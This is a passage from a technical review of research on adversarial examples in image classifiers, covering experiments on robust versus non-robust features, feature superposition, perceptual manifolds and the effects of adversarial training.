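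However, the attack also moves robust features slightly towards the target class, too little to change what the picture shows but perhaps enough for a network to learn from. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on the random-target images using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean ones. Robust features therefore explain part of the 63.3%, and more complex ones might leak more.

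The other version of the training set avoids the leakage problem. Each class received the label of the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned to recognise the visible objects would fit these training labels perfectly but call clean dogs frogs at test time. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of clean photographs and the shifted label for only 16.2%. Goh's linear model got 6.8% right on this version, worse than guessing, so there was no sign of leakage.

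As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with perturbations from an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. The new network learned from the visible objects instead, giving the shifted label for 65.5% of clean photographs and the correct label for 5.8%. The original result therefore depends on what ordinary networks' perturbations contain. Crawford and colleagues replicated that result in 2026, with accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for shifted labels.

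Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that these experiments are a special case of learning from errors. He trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it too generalised to the original test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* with the example of a mediocre model that labels green pictures "frog". A network trained on its mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify real frogs. Learning another model's associations raises accuracy on real photographs only if those associations are predictive. This seems right, and it means that the perturbations contain predictive information. It doesn't settle how a network encodes that information, so Gorton and Lewis's explanation in terms of superposition remains possible.

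The experiments also support the explanation that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks use the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the shifted-label images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled, after normal training, by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Filtering the training images

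Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. For each training image, they chose a second image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same activations for both images in its last layer before the class scores. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Because they chose the second image at random, whatever is left of it can't predict that label. In principle, only the features that the adversarially trained network uses are still predictive.

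They called the result a robust dataset. For comparison, they used an ordinary network to make a non-robust dataset in the same way. The table gives accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs. Perturbation budgets are Euclidean lengths.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
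| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network much more robust. Engstrom and colleagues take this as a counterexample to any claim that a particular architecture or optimisation method makes networks vulnerable regardless of the dataset. But the robust features in the data came from an adversarially trained network, and the new network recovered only part of that network's robustness.

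Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later tested robust datasets with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks. With a budget of 4/255 per colour value, a classifier trained normally on such a dataset was about 12% accurate. This budget allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.87, so the test was also harsher than the original. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, accuracy was about 19%, close to the original figure.

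### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran agreed that ordinary attacks find predictive features, but he showed that other attacks need not. He attacked one network while keeping ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, on the correct answer. For a target class t and correct class y, his method looks for a small change that makes

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

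as small as possible, where L is the loss, f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the other ten. The first term rewards fooling f. The second penalises any change that the other networks would also take as evidence for a different class.

At a budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's method fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, about as often as an ordinary attack. Ordinary adversarial examples also made a newly trained network give the target class 52.1% of the time, but Nakkiran's did so only 0.8% of the time. When Nakkiran trained a network on his examples with shifted labels, it gave the correct label for only 2.5% of clean photographs and the shifted label for 75.9%. The network had learned from the visible objects because the perturbations contained nothing useful.

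In his comparison run with ordinary attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of clean photographs and the shifted label for 40.4%, so it relied more on visible objects than on hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite with a smaller limit on the perturbation, measured by Euclidean distance. Both results are evidence that networks learn hidden patterns, but whether a network relies more on those patterns or on visible objects depends on the set-up.

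Nakkiran also constructed a task without any fragile patterns in the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that only checks whether an image is dark or light withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a network trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels gave a different answer on almost all test images after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data. It became fragile by memorising the wrong labels, which requires a function that changes steeply between nearly identical images. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem rests on a similar link between fitting noise and steepness.

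Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from predictive features, and that fixing bugs in models would therefore not be enough. They also pointed out that the examples from which nothing can be learned are the ones that don't transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what proportion of adversarial examples come from predictive features.

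### Whether the hidden patterns belong to visible objects

A fragile pattern might be an accident of the dataset, unrelated to the object, or it might be a small part of something people do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested which is true. They trained networks on relabelled images in which only fragile patterns predicted the label. They then tested these networks on photographs filtered through an adversarially trained network, so that only robust features should predict the label. If the fragile patterns were independent accidents, the filtering would remove them and the networks would do no better than chance.

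The networks did better than guessing, though not by much. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a network trained on random-target images got 21% to 23% of the filtered photographs right. Leakage could explain this, so Springer and colleagues also trained a network on shifted labels. Robust features count against the correct answer in that network, so it should score below chance unless fragile patterns survive in the filtered photographs. It scored 11% to 14%. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, the corresponding network scored 22% to 24%.

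The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but the ImageNet result is good evidence that at least some fragile patterns occur together with the visible parts of objects. On this account, networks respond to real parts of a dog but give too much weight to fine details that are easy to alter. Springer and colleagues cannot say how common such patterns are, and some other fragile patterns may still be accidental features of the dataset.

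Their account also implies that if different networks pick out different details of the same visible parts, robust features should be more alike across networks than fragile ones. Adversarial examples that change robust features should therefore transfer better. Springer and colleagues found that examples made for a slightly robust network did transfer better than those made for an ordinary one, especially in attacks meant to produce a particular wrong class.

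### Networks that learn without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues doubted that a pattern should count as a real feature if it helps only with predicting labels. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. For each method, they then fitted a linear classifier to the activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the method reached with normal photographs.

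With the robust dataset, the worst of these ratios was 0.791, so every method kept at least 79% of its usual accuracy. With the non-robust dataset, the worst ratio was 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same, though they transferred well between three architectures trained with labels. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

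The measurements are strong evidence against the idea that any good learner would find these patterns. They are weaker evidence that the patterns are "not real features". A faint pattern can predict the label well and still be of little use for filling in a patch, so a network trained to fill in patches need not encode it. The group compares non-robust features to backdoors, meaningless marks added to the training images of one class. But normal photographs don't contain backdoor marks, so a network that had learned only such marks would fail on them. The networks of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on normal photographs, so they must have learned patterns that occur there.

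### Sorting adversarial examples into bugs and features

If both kinds of adversarial example exist, the next step is to count them. Crawford and colleagues define an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that works without adding or removing predictive features of the data. To detect bugs, they averaged the class probabilities of their four comparison networks, which differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and computed

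score = JS(original image, attacked image) / average JS between clean images of the two classes

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge. A score near 1 means the attack changed the four networks' answer about as much as replacing a real cat with a real dog would. A score near 0 means the attack hardly affected the four networks and exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network.

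The group checked in two ways that the score measures what it should. First, they built relabelled training sets with Nakkiran's method, which produces low scores by design. The new networks reached only 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with shifted labels. Second, they altered adversarial images with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training, which push a network towards features that survive them. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images kept their target label. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

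The next table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a score below 0.10. A dash means the group gives no figure.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Ordinary training on a robust dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
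| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

Against ordinary networks, attacks with very small budgets mostly exploit bugs, while attacks with the usual budget of 8/255 almost always manipulate features that other networks use too. This helps reconcile Nakkiran with Ilyas and colleagues. Bugs are plentiful, but standard attacks tend to move past them because they keep increasing the network's confidence in the wrong class until they have used the whole budget. When an attack alters an image by 8/255, there may therefore also have been a bug much closer to the original image, so the table shows what attacks do rather than what the nearest error looks like.

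Adversarial training protects against both weaknesses. The smallest change that manipulated shared features averaged about 3/255 for an ordinary network and about 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. Few attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded at small budgets, so it was also well protected against bugs.

Sharpness-aware training affects only the bugs. It favors weights whose loss stays low even when the weights change slightly. Crawford and colleagues tried it because they had found that the loss around a bug has a sharp minimum, while the loss around other adversarial examples is about as smooth as around normal photographs. With a budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, but with 3/255, only from 3.7% to 7.5%. The smallest change needed to manipulate shared features was the same as for an ordinary network. These results are evidence against earlier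 researchers' suggestion that this kind of training teaches more robust features.

The group also used the score to explain why networks trained on robust datasets are less robust than adversarially trained ones. In their replication, a network trained on a robust dataset had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. If the filtered images contained only robust features, the remaining successful attacks should have been bugs, with low scores, but fewer than a tenth of those at 8/255 had scores below 0.10. When the group repeated the filtering procedure with the new network, the resulting images looked like those from an ordinary network, showing that non-robust features had come back.

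Their explanation builds on work by Springer and colleagues. If robust features consist partly of fragile details, no filter can keep the features and discard the details. An ordinary network trained on the filtered images can therefore relearn them. This weakens the claim that vulnerability is a property of the dataset, because a network can learn either a robust or a fragile way of recognising a class from the same pictures, depending partly on how it is trained.

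These results all come from one family of convolutional networks, tested on CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. The score also assumes that networks with the same design and data learn the same features but have different bugs. If the shared design caused the same weakness in all five networks, the score would wrongly count it as a feature of the data. The relabelling experiments reduce this concern because they worked across architectures and on clean photographs, but they show only that the patterns are predictive.

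### Whether a hidden predictive pattern is a defect

Buckner argues that participants in the debate have treated everything in an image as either signal or noise and have neglected artifacts, which are predictive but come partly from the way an instrument or a brain processes its input. For example, when he lived in Germany, he had migraine auras (jagged patterns across the field of vision) only when cycling through one sunny forest. An aura perfectly predicted that he was there, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

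An artifact can also give accurate information about one feature of a signal while misrepresenting another. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump (the Gibbs phenomenon). The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. Similarly, a fragile pattern could predict the label of a normal photograph well but be misleading about what an altered one shows.

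A pattern can be real, rather than an artifact, even if people can't see it. Many birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that most people miss. Buckner also discusses AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold. On its first entry in the field's main competition, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that it relies on complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain, much like the features that make image classifiers vulnerable. If so, we would lose knowledge by dismissing every pattern that people can't grasp.

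Philosophers have an older version of this problem. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone can't explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that works well enough, but this practical justification leaves open whether a different learner could succeed with different categories. Networks that classify new photographs by patterns invisible to people may be such learners. The networks trained on relabelled images also reached accuracies of 55% for random targets and 44% for shifted labels on a separately collected test set, so the patterns are not peculiar to one set of test images.

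Buckner suggests that researchers could identify artifacts by classifying the features and tracing what causes each type, starting from distinctions like Goh's. They could also check whether different methods find the same feature. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Different architectures trained with labels learn the same fragile patterns, but the methods that Li, Wang and colleagues tested mostly don't find them.

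The third way is to intervene on the feature and see what else changes. Treating Buckner's migraine would not change the forest. Erasing a faint pattern from a photograph of a dog leaves the dog unchanged, but so does painting over its ears in the photograph, so a fair test would change the animal or the camera and see whether the pattern changes too. A pattern that changes with the dog's fur carries information about the dog, while one that changes with the lens or the image compression is an artifact. The experiments here changed only stored images and networks, so they can't show which kind most patterns are.

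Even a real pattern can be unsafe to rely on. A guard who recognises employees by their badges uses a real correlation and is right almost every day, but badges alone aren't enough to keep out an impostor who copies one. Similarly, a network's reliance on a fragile pattern is harmless unless someone might alter the images, in which case it is a serious weakness.

Ilyas and colleagues also study a mathematical model with two normally distributed classes, and show that vulnerability arises when the attacker's measure of distance differs from the one that fits the data. Suppose one measurement averages 1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is better evidence, because its mean lies two standard deviations from zero instead of one. But an attacker can reverse it with a change of 0.2, compared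 with 2 for the first. An accurate classifier should rely heavily on the second measurement, and it is fragile only because equal changes to the two measurements count equally against the attacker's budget.

This defence works only where the fragile evidence adds accuracy that robust evidence can't provide. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a two-dimensional task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one. Relying on the fragile feature is a defect there because it gains nothing. CIFAR-10 seems to combine the two cases. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%, so fragile patterns may be necessary for some photographs. But the adversarially trained network also classified about 71% of the test photographs correctly under attacks of length 0.5, while the ordinary network classified none correctly.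 Robust evidence was therefore sufficient for most photographs, but the fragile patterns could outweigh it in the ordinary network.

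## Measurements of how networks encode features and classes

The relabelling experiments showed that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the label, but not how a network stores them. If it stores them along overlapping directions, small changes to many of them could together make the network detect another pattern that isn't in the input. Researchers have tested this idea on the activations of small artificial networks and, less directly, on those of image classifiers. One group has instead measured how much the images that a network assigns to the same class can vary.

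### How features in superposition disturb one another

Suppose a layer has m units, so that its activations form a list h of m numbers. Each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 in this m-dimensional space. The activations are the sum of the directions of all features in the input, each multiplied by the feature's strength aᵢ. A later layer reads the strength of feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives

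vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i other than j

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is the interference from other features. The overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. With more than m features, some overlaps can't be 0, so some features must interfere.

The simplest example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5, so the readout of the first feature is a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 raises a₁ and lowers a₂ and a₃, which increases the readout by 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2, twice as much as if the directions were perpendicular.

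With more features, the effect can be much larger. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, a typical pair overlaps by about 0.2. Changes of 0.1 to all 100 inputs could then move one readout by about 0.1 + 99 × 0.1 × 0.2, or roughly 2. As in a linear classifier, many small contributions add up, but here they come from fitting 100 features into 20 dimensions rather than from evidence in the data about the feature. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change instead, the readout moves only about 2.2 times as far as it would without overlap.

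Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if the features are sparse, meaning most are absent from any one input. If only the second of the three features is present, with a strength of 1, the readout of the first is −0.5. A unit that replaces negative results with zero removes this error. The network can also subtract a small constant from each readout to remove weak positive interference. An attacker can overwhelm these corrections by activating many features at once.

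Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out this hypothesis and linked it to adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x into fewer units and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W are the feature directions. When most features were present in every input, the network represented only as many features as it had units and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it represented more of them, with overlapping directions.

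The group then attacked these networks with changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues note that the networks may remain vulnerable even with unlimited training data, because storing extra features lowers the average error. In that case, the overlapping encoding that makes them vulnerable is the best solution to the training objective, which does not include robustness.

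*Toy Models of Superposition* is hesitant about how much the link between superposition and adversarial examples applies to real networks, since there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition. Its discussion still includes the link, with a "perhaps", among the findings likely to generalise. It describes the exact geometric arrangements as much less certain to do so.

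### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 units, to test whether superposition affects vulnerability and vice versa. They first trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, from inputs with every feature present to inputs with only a tenth present. Sparser data produced more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. With the attack Elhage's group had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

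The one exception to the trend was a temporary drop in vulnerability when the networks' features formed opposite pairs. Each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has fewer inputs to combine.

Changing the sparsity also changes the networks' test inputs, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by running the reverse experiment, in which they trained new networks at the same sparsity levels on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. Elhage's group had seen a similar effect in a brief trial, but had to use attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to remove superposition completely.

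The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. In the pair that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, features overlapped about half as much on average in the robust network. Two networks can therefore pack the same number of features into a layer and still differ in robustness.

### Predicting attacks from the arrangement of features

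If interference makes attacks possible, the arrangement of the features should determine what an attack looks like. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The network receives evidence for k classes and has to name the class with the most evidence, but all the evidence must pass through m units. A formula gives the correct answer, so the group could recompute it after every attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

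For this network, the most effective change of a given length, for an attack from class s to class t, is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (w_t − w_s)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In the trained networks, the direction that encodes evidence for a class was nearly the same as the one that reads it. An attacker should therefore change the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_t − w_s.

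For example, let class 1 have the direction w₁ = (1, 0) and class 2 the direction w₂ = (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, it overlaps equally with both, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 instead has the direction (1, −1)/√2, its overlap with w₂ − w₁ is −√2, while the overlaps of classes 1 and 2 are −1 and 1. The attack should then change the evidence for class 3 the most.

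Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the changes that a standard gradient attack found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of 0.

This close match is weaker evidence than it seems. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient attack should match it whether or not the features overlap. The match confirms that overlaps affect the attack when they exist, but it doesn't show that an attack requires them.

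The tests that varied the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer. The group then increased the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table shows robust accuracy, which is lowered by the network's ordinary errors as well as by successful attacks.

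| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding clearly contributed to the fall in robust accuracy, since the greater difficulty of tasks with more classes doesn't fully explain it. The network with 10 classes in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, while the one with 8 classes in two dimensions had only 11.1%. The ratio of classes to dimensions isn't the only factor, though, because the wider network did better at every ratio above 1.

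Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, its features overlap by the same amounts, so the same change to the input works best against both. The group trained networks from different random starting weights on three versions of the data. When the evidence for different classes was independent, the networks arranged their features in unrelated ways, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the classes were ordered in a circle and each tended to occur with its neighbours, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

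All of these networks had the same task and needed the same features, so the 5% figure is evidence that sharing useful features isn't enough for attacks to transfer. But it doesn't rule out the explanation that Ilyas and colleagues give for photographs. Correlations make evidence for one class a weak clue to others, so the data with the highest transfer rate contained additional predictive patterns.

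### Looking for the same mechanism in image classifiers

Stevinson's group next trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. Just before the class scores, they inserted a narrow layer with between 2 and 10 units for the ten classes. If classes overlap in this layer, an attack that changes the truck and car scores to get a truck classified as a car should also raise or lower the ship and horse scores in a predictable way. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects on the other eight classes was 0.89 with two units and 0.16 with ten. The group found the same trend in two other types of network.

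Output layers often compute more scores than they have input activations. The classifier ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 activations, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for over 128,000 possible next tokens from 4,096 activations.

However, widening the layer barely made the classifiers more robust. At a budget of 2/255, the CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 11.5% with two units and 13.8% with ten, while its clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. The attacks succeeded on about 80% of the images that the two-unit network had classified correctly, and on about 85% of those that the ten-unit network had. Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded photographs rose with clean accuracy, from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues cite this contrast as evidence that vulnerability doesn't come only from a lack of capacity.

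The average overlap between classes in the last layer fell from 0.61 to 0.12 with almost no gain in robustness, which is evidence against this overlap being the main reason that attacks on these networks succeed. Features in earlier layers may still have been in superposition, and the experiment did nothing to separate them. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They note that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change, which may be something other than superposition in networks with more room for features.

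To study earlier layers, researchers first have to identify the features the network uses. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network trained on the activations of one layer. It is trained to convert each pattern of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to reconstruct the original pattern from that list. Each entry has its own direction in the space of activations, and researchers treat that direction as a candidate feature.

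Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet-18, one trained normally on ImageNet and the others trained adversarially with increasing budgets. They fixed the number of nonzero entries in each encoding at 8, 16 or 32 and measured the reconstruction error, which was smaller for more robust networks. A layer with more features in superposition should be harder to reconstruct from a fixed number of entries, so they concluded that adversarial training had reduced superposition. They could not test whether changing superposition affects robustness, because they had no way to change it in a real network.

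Adversarial training makes a network ignore many fine details of an image, which could explain the lower reconstruction error, because activations that carry less information are easier to reconstruct whether or not the remaining features overlap. The researchers could think of no explanation except reduced overlap between features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values and which still scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that the network uses.

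Attacks also increased the number of active entries. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images altered by a strong multi-step attack. Such an increase would be expected if attacks activate many interfering features at once, but the autoencoder may also use many entries to represent any unusual pattern of activations. However, a simpler one-step attack raised the average only to 128.

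The survey concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks or whether those networks would be vulnerable without it. This seems right, because the toy results are strong only where the experimenters know every feature. In image classifiers, the only experiment that directly changed the amount of overlap left robustness almost unchanged.

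### The set of images that a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues studied which inputs a network assigns to a class, rather than the network's internal features. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all possible inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. For "cat", this includes every image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, whatever it looks like to a person.

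1. Choose every pixel value at random between 0 and 1, which gives an image of pure noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's log-probability and change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
3. Reset any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability exceeds 90%.

They then measured how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

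(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th of their principal directions. If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates.

| Network and image size | Dimensions of image space | Participation ratio, samples | Participation ratio, natural images |
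|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-sized images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-sized images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP is a network that scores how well an image matches a written description, so the group used a minimum score instead of a probability. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise.

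A second measure of dimension uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. It gave about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the ordinary classifier's samples. The figure of 500 is a lower bound because an accurate estimate would require an enormous number of samples.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the images that a network calls cats fill nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them. To make the argument precise, they modelled a class as a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions, and calculated its expected squared distance from a random image:

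(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each dimension in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d dimensions, only the distance from the image to the ellipsoid's surface counts. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

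In the formula, the distance also depends on the object's size, not just its number of dimensions. A ball with a radius of 1 in all 3,072 dimensions has a squared distance of about 468 from a random image, not much less than the roughly 509 for an object with only 20 dimensions. The simulated ellipsoids came close to random images because they were also large, with radii between 6 and 30. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of only 1.74. The model therefore illustrates a tendency but doesn't predict the size of real adversarial perturbations.

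The group then studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach their perceptual manifolds. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images. ImageNet classifiers showed the same pattern.

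### Whether the random starting points inflate the figures

Images of uniform noise vary equally in every direction, so their participation ratio is nearly 3,072. A tiny change to such an image is enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat with high confidence. The resulting samples are almost the same as the starting noise, so a ratio of about 3,060 is expected. The group also analyzed spatial frequencies and found that samples from ordinary networks were effectively white noise.

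The network does accept these images as cats, so the finding isn't false, but the figure depends on where the search starts. A search that started from photographs of dogs and trucks would also need only small changes, and its samples would vary much as photographs do, with a participation ratio probably much closer to 10. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from natural images but compared only the distances. These were slightly smaller than the distances from noise, and the two were strongly correlated across networks. This supports their claim about distance but doesn't test the number of dimensions.

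The comparison with people is also uneven, because the network's set contains every input it accepts, while the human set contains only natural photographs. People also recognise cats in cartoons, negatives and noisy photographs. Such pictures would probably not bring the human figure close to 3,060, but nobody has measured how much they would raise it.

The starting points also affect what the correlation across networks can show. Robust networks are designed so that small changes have little effect, so the search must alter the noise more before the network becomes confident. Larger changes leave less of the original randomness, which lowers the participation ratio. Robust accuracy, distance and participation ratio may therefore all partly measure how much an image must change before the network assigns it to another class, and one would expect them to be correlated whatever causes the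 vulnerability.

The 90% confidence threshold could make the robust network's samples less varied. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are often at least 95% confident in their correct answers, but robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident. The threshold therefore selects typical images for an ordinary network but unusually convincing ones for a robust network.

None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have a low-dimensional perceptual manifold, so the study can't show whether reducing the dimension would improve robustness. A better test would be to reduce the dimension directly, without training on attacked images, and then measure robust accuracy. One network in the study had a robust accuracy of 43% even though its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and all its samples looked like noise, which suggests that dimension and robustness are only loosely related.

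The most robust networks provide better evidence that some part of the encoding has improved. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the search turned noise into recognisable deer, dogs and horses, and these classes had participation ratios of only 80, 133 and 140. The starting noise contains no animals, so it can't explain these pictures. Even so, the main directions of variation in robust networks' samples matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

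### What adversarial training changes inside a network

These recognisable pictures fit an older finding. Gorton and Lewis cite *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) as evidence that adversarially trained networks have more units that correspond to concepts people understand. If adversarial training also makes features more meaningful to people, that would support the view that ordinary training produces a worse encoding than the task requires.

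Earlier measurements by Dong and colleagues gave more mixed results. They counted the units that matched a labelled visual concept on real images and on adversarial ones. They also trained versions of the same networks on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, adding a penalty for any difference between the activations for a clean image and its altered copy. The table gives the share of units that matched textures and objects.

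| Network | Textures, real images | Textures, attacked images | Objects, real images | Objects, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ordinary training | 11.9% | 2.9% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 18.0% | 14.1% | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 12.7% | 4.3% | 33.8% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 21.3% | 15.0% | 33.8% | 6.8% |

Most object detectors in the ordinary networks stopped matching their objects under attack. Adversarial training preserved many more texture detectors in both networks, but it preserved object detectors only in VGG-16. On real images, it increased the share of texture detectors but not of object detectors. These networks were only moderately robust because the training used a weak one-step attack. Stronger adversarial training may affect object detectors differently.

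Superposition may explain any gain in clarity. If adversarial training makes a network store fewer features, the features interfere less with each other and more of them can have their own unit. Elhage's group predicted this in 2022, and also predicted that robust networks would be less accurate because they have room for fewer features.

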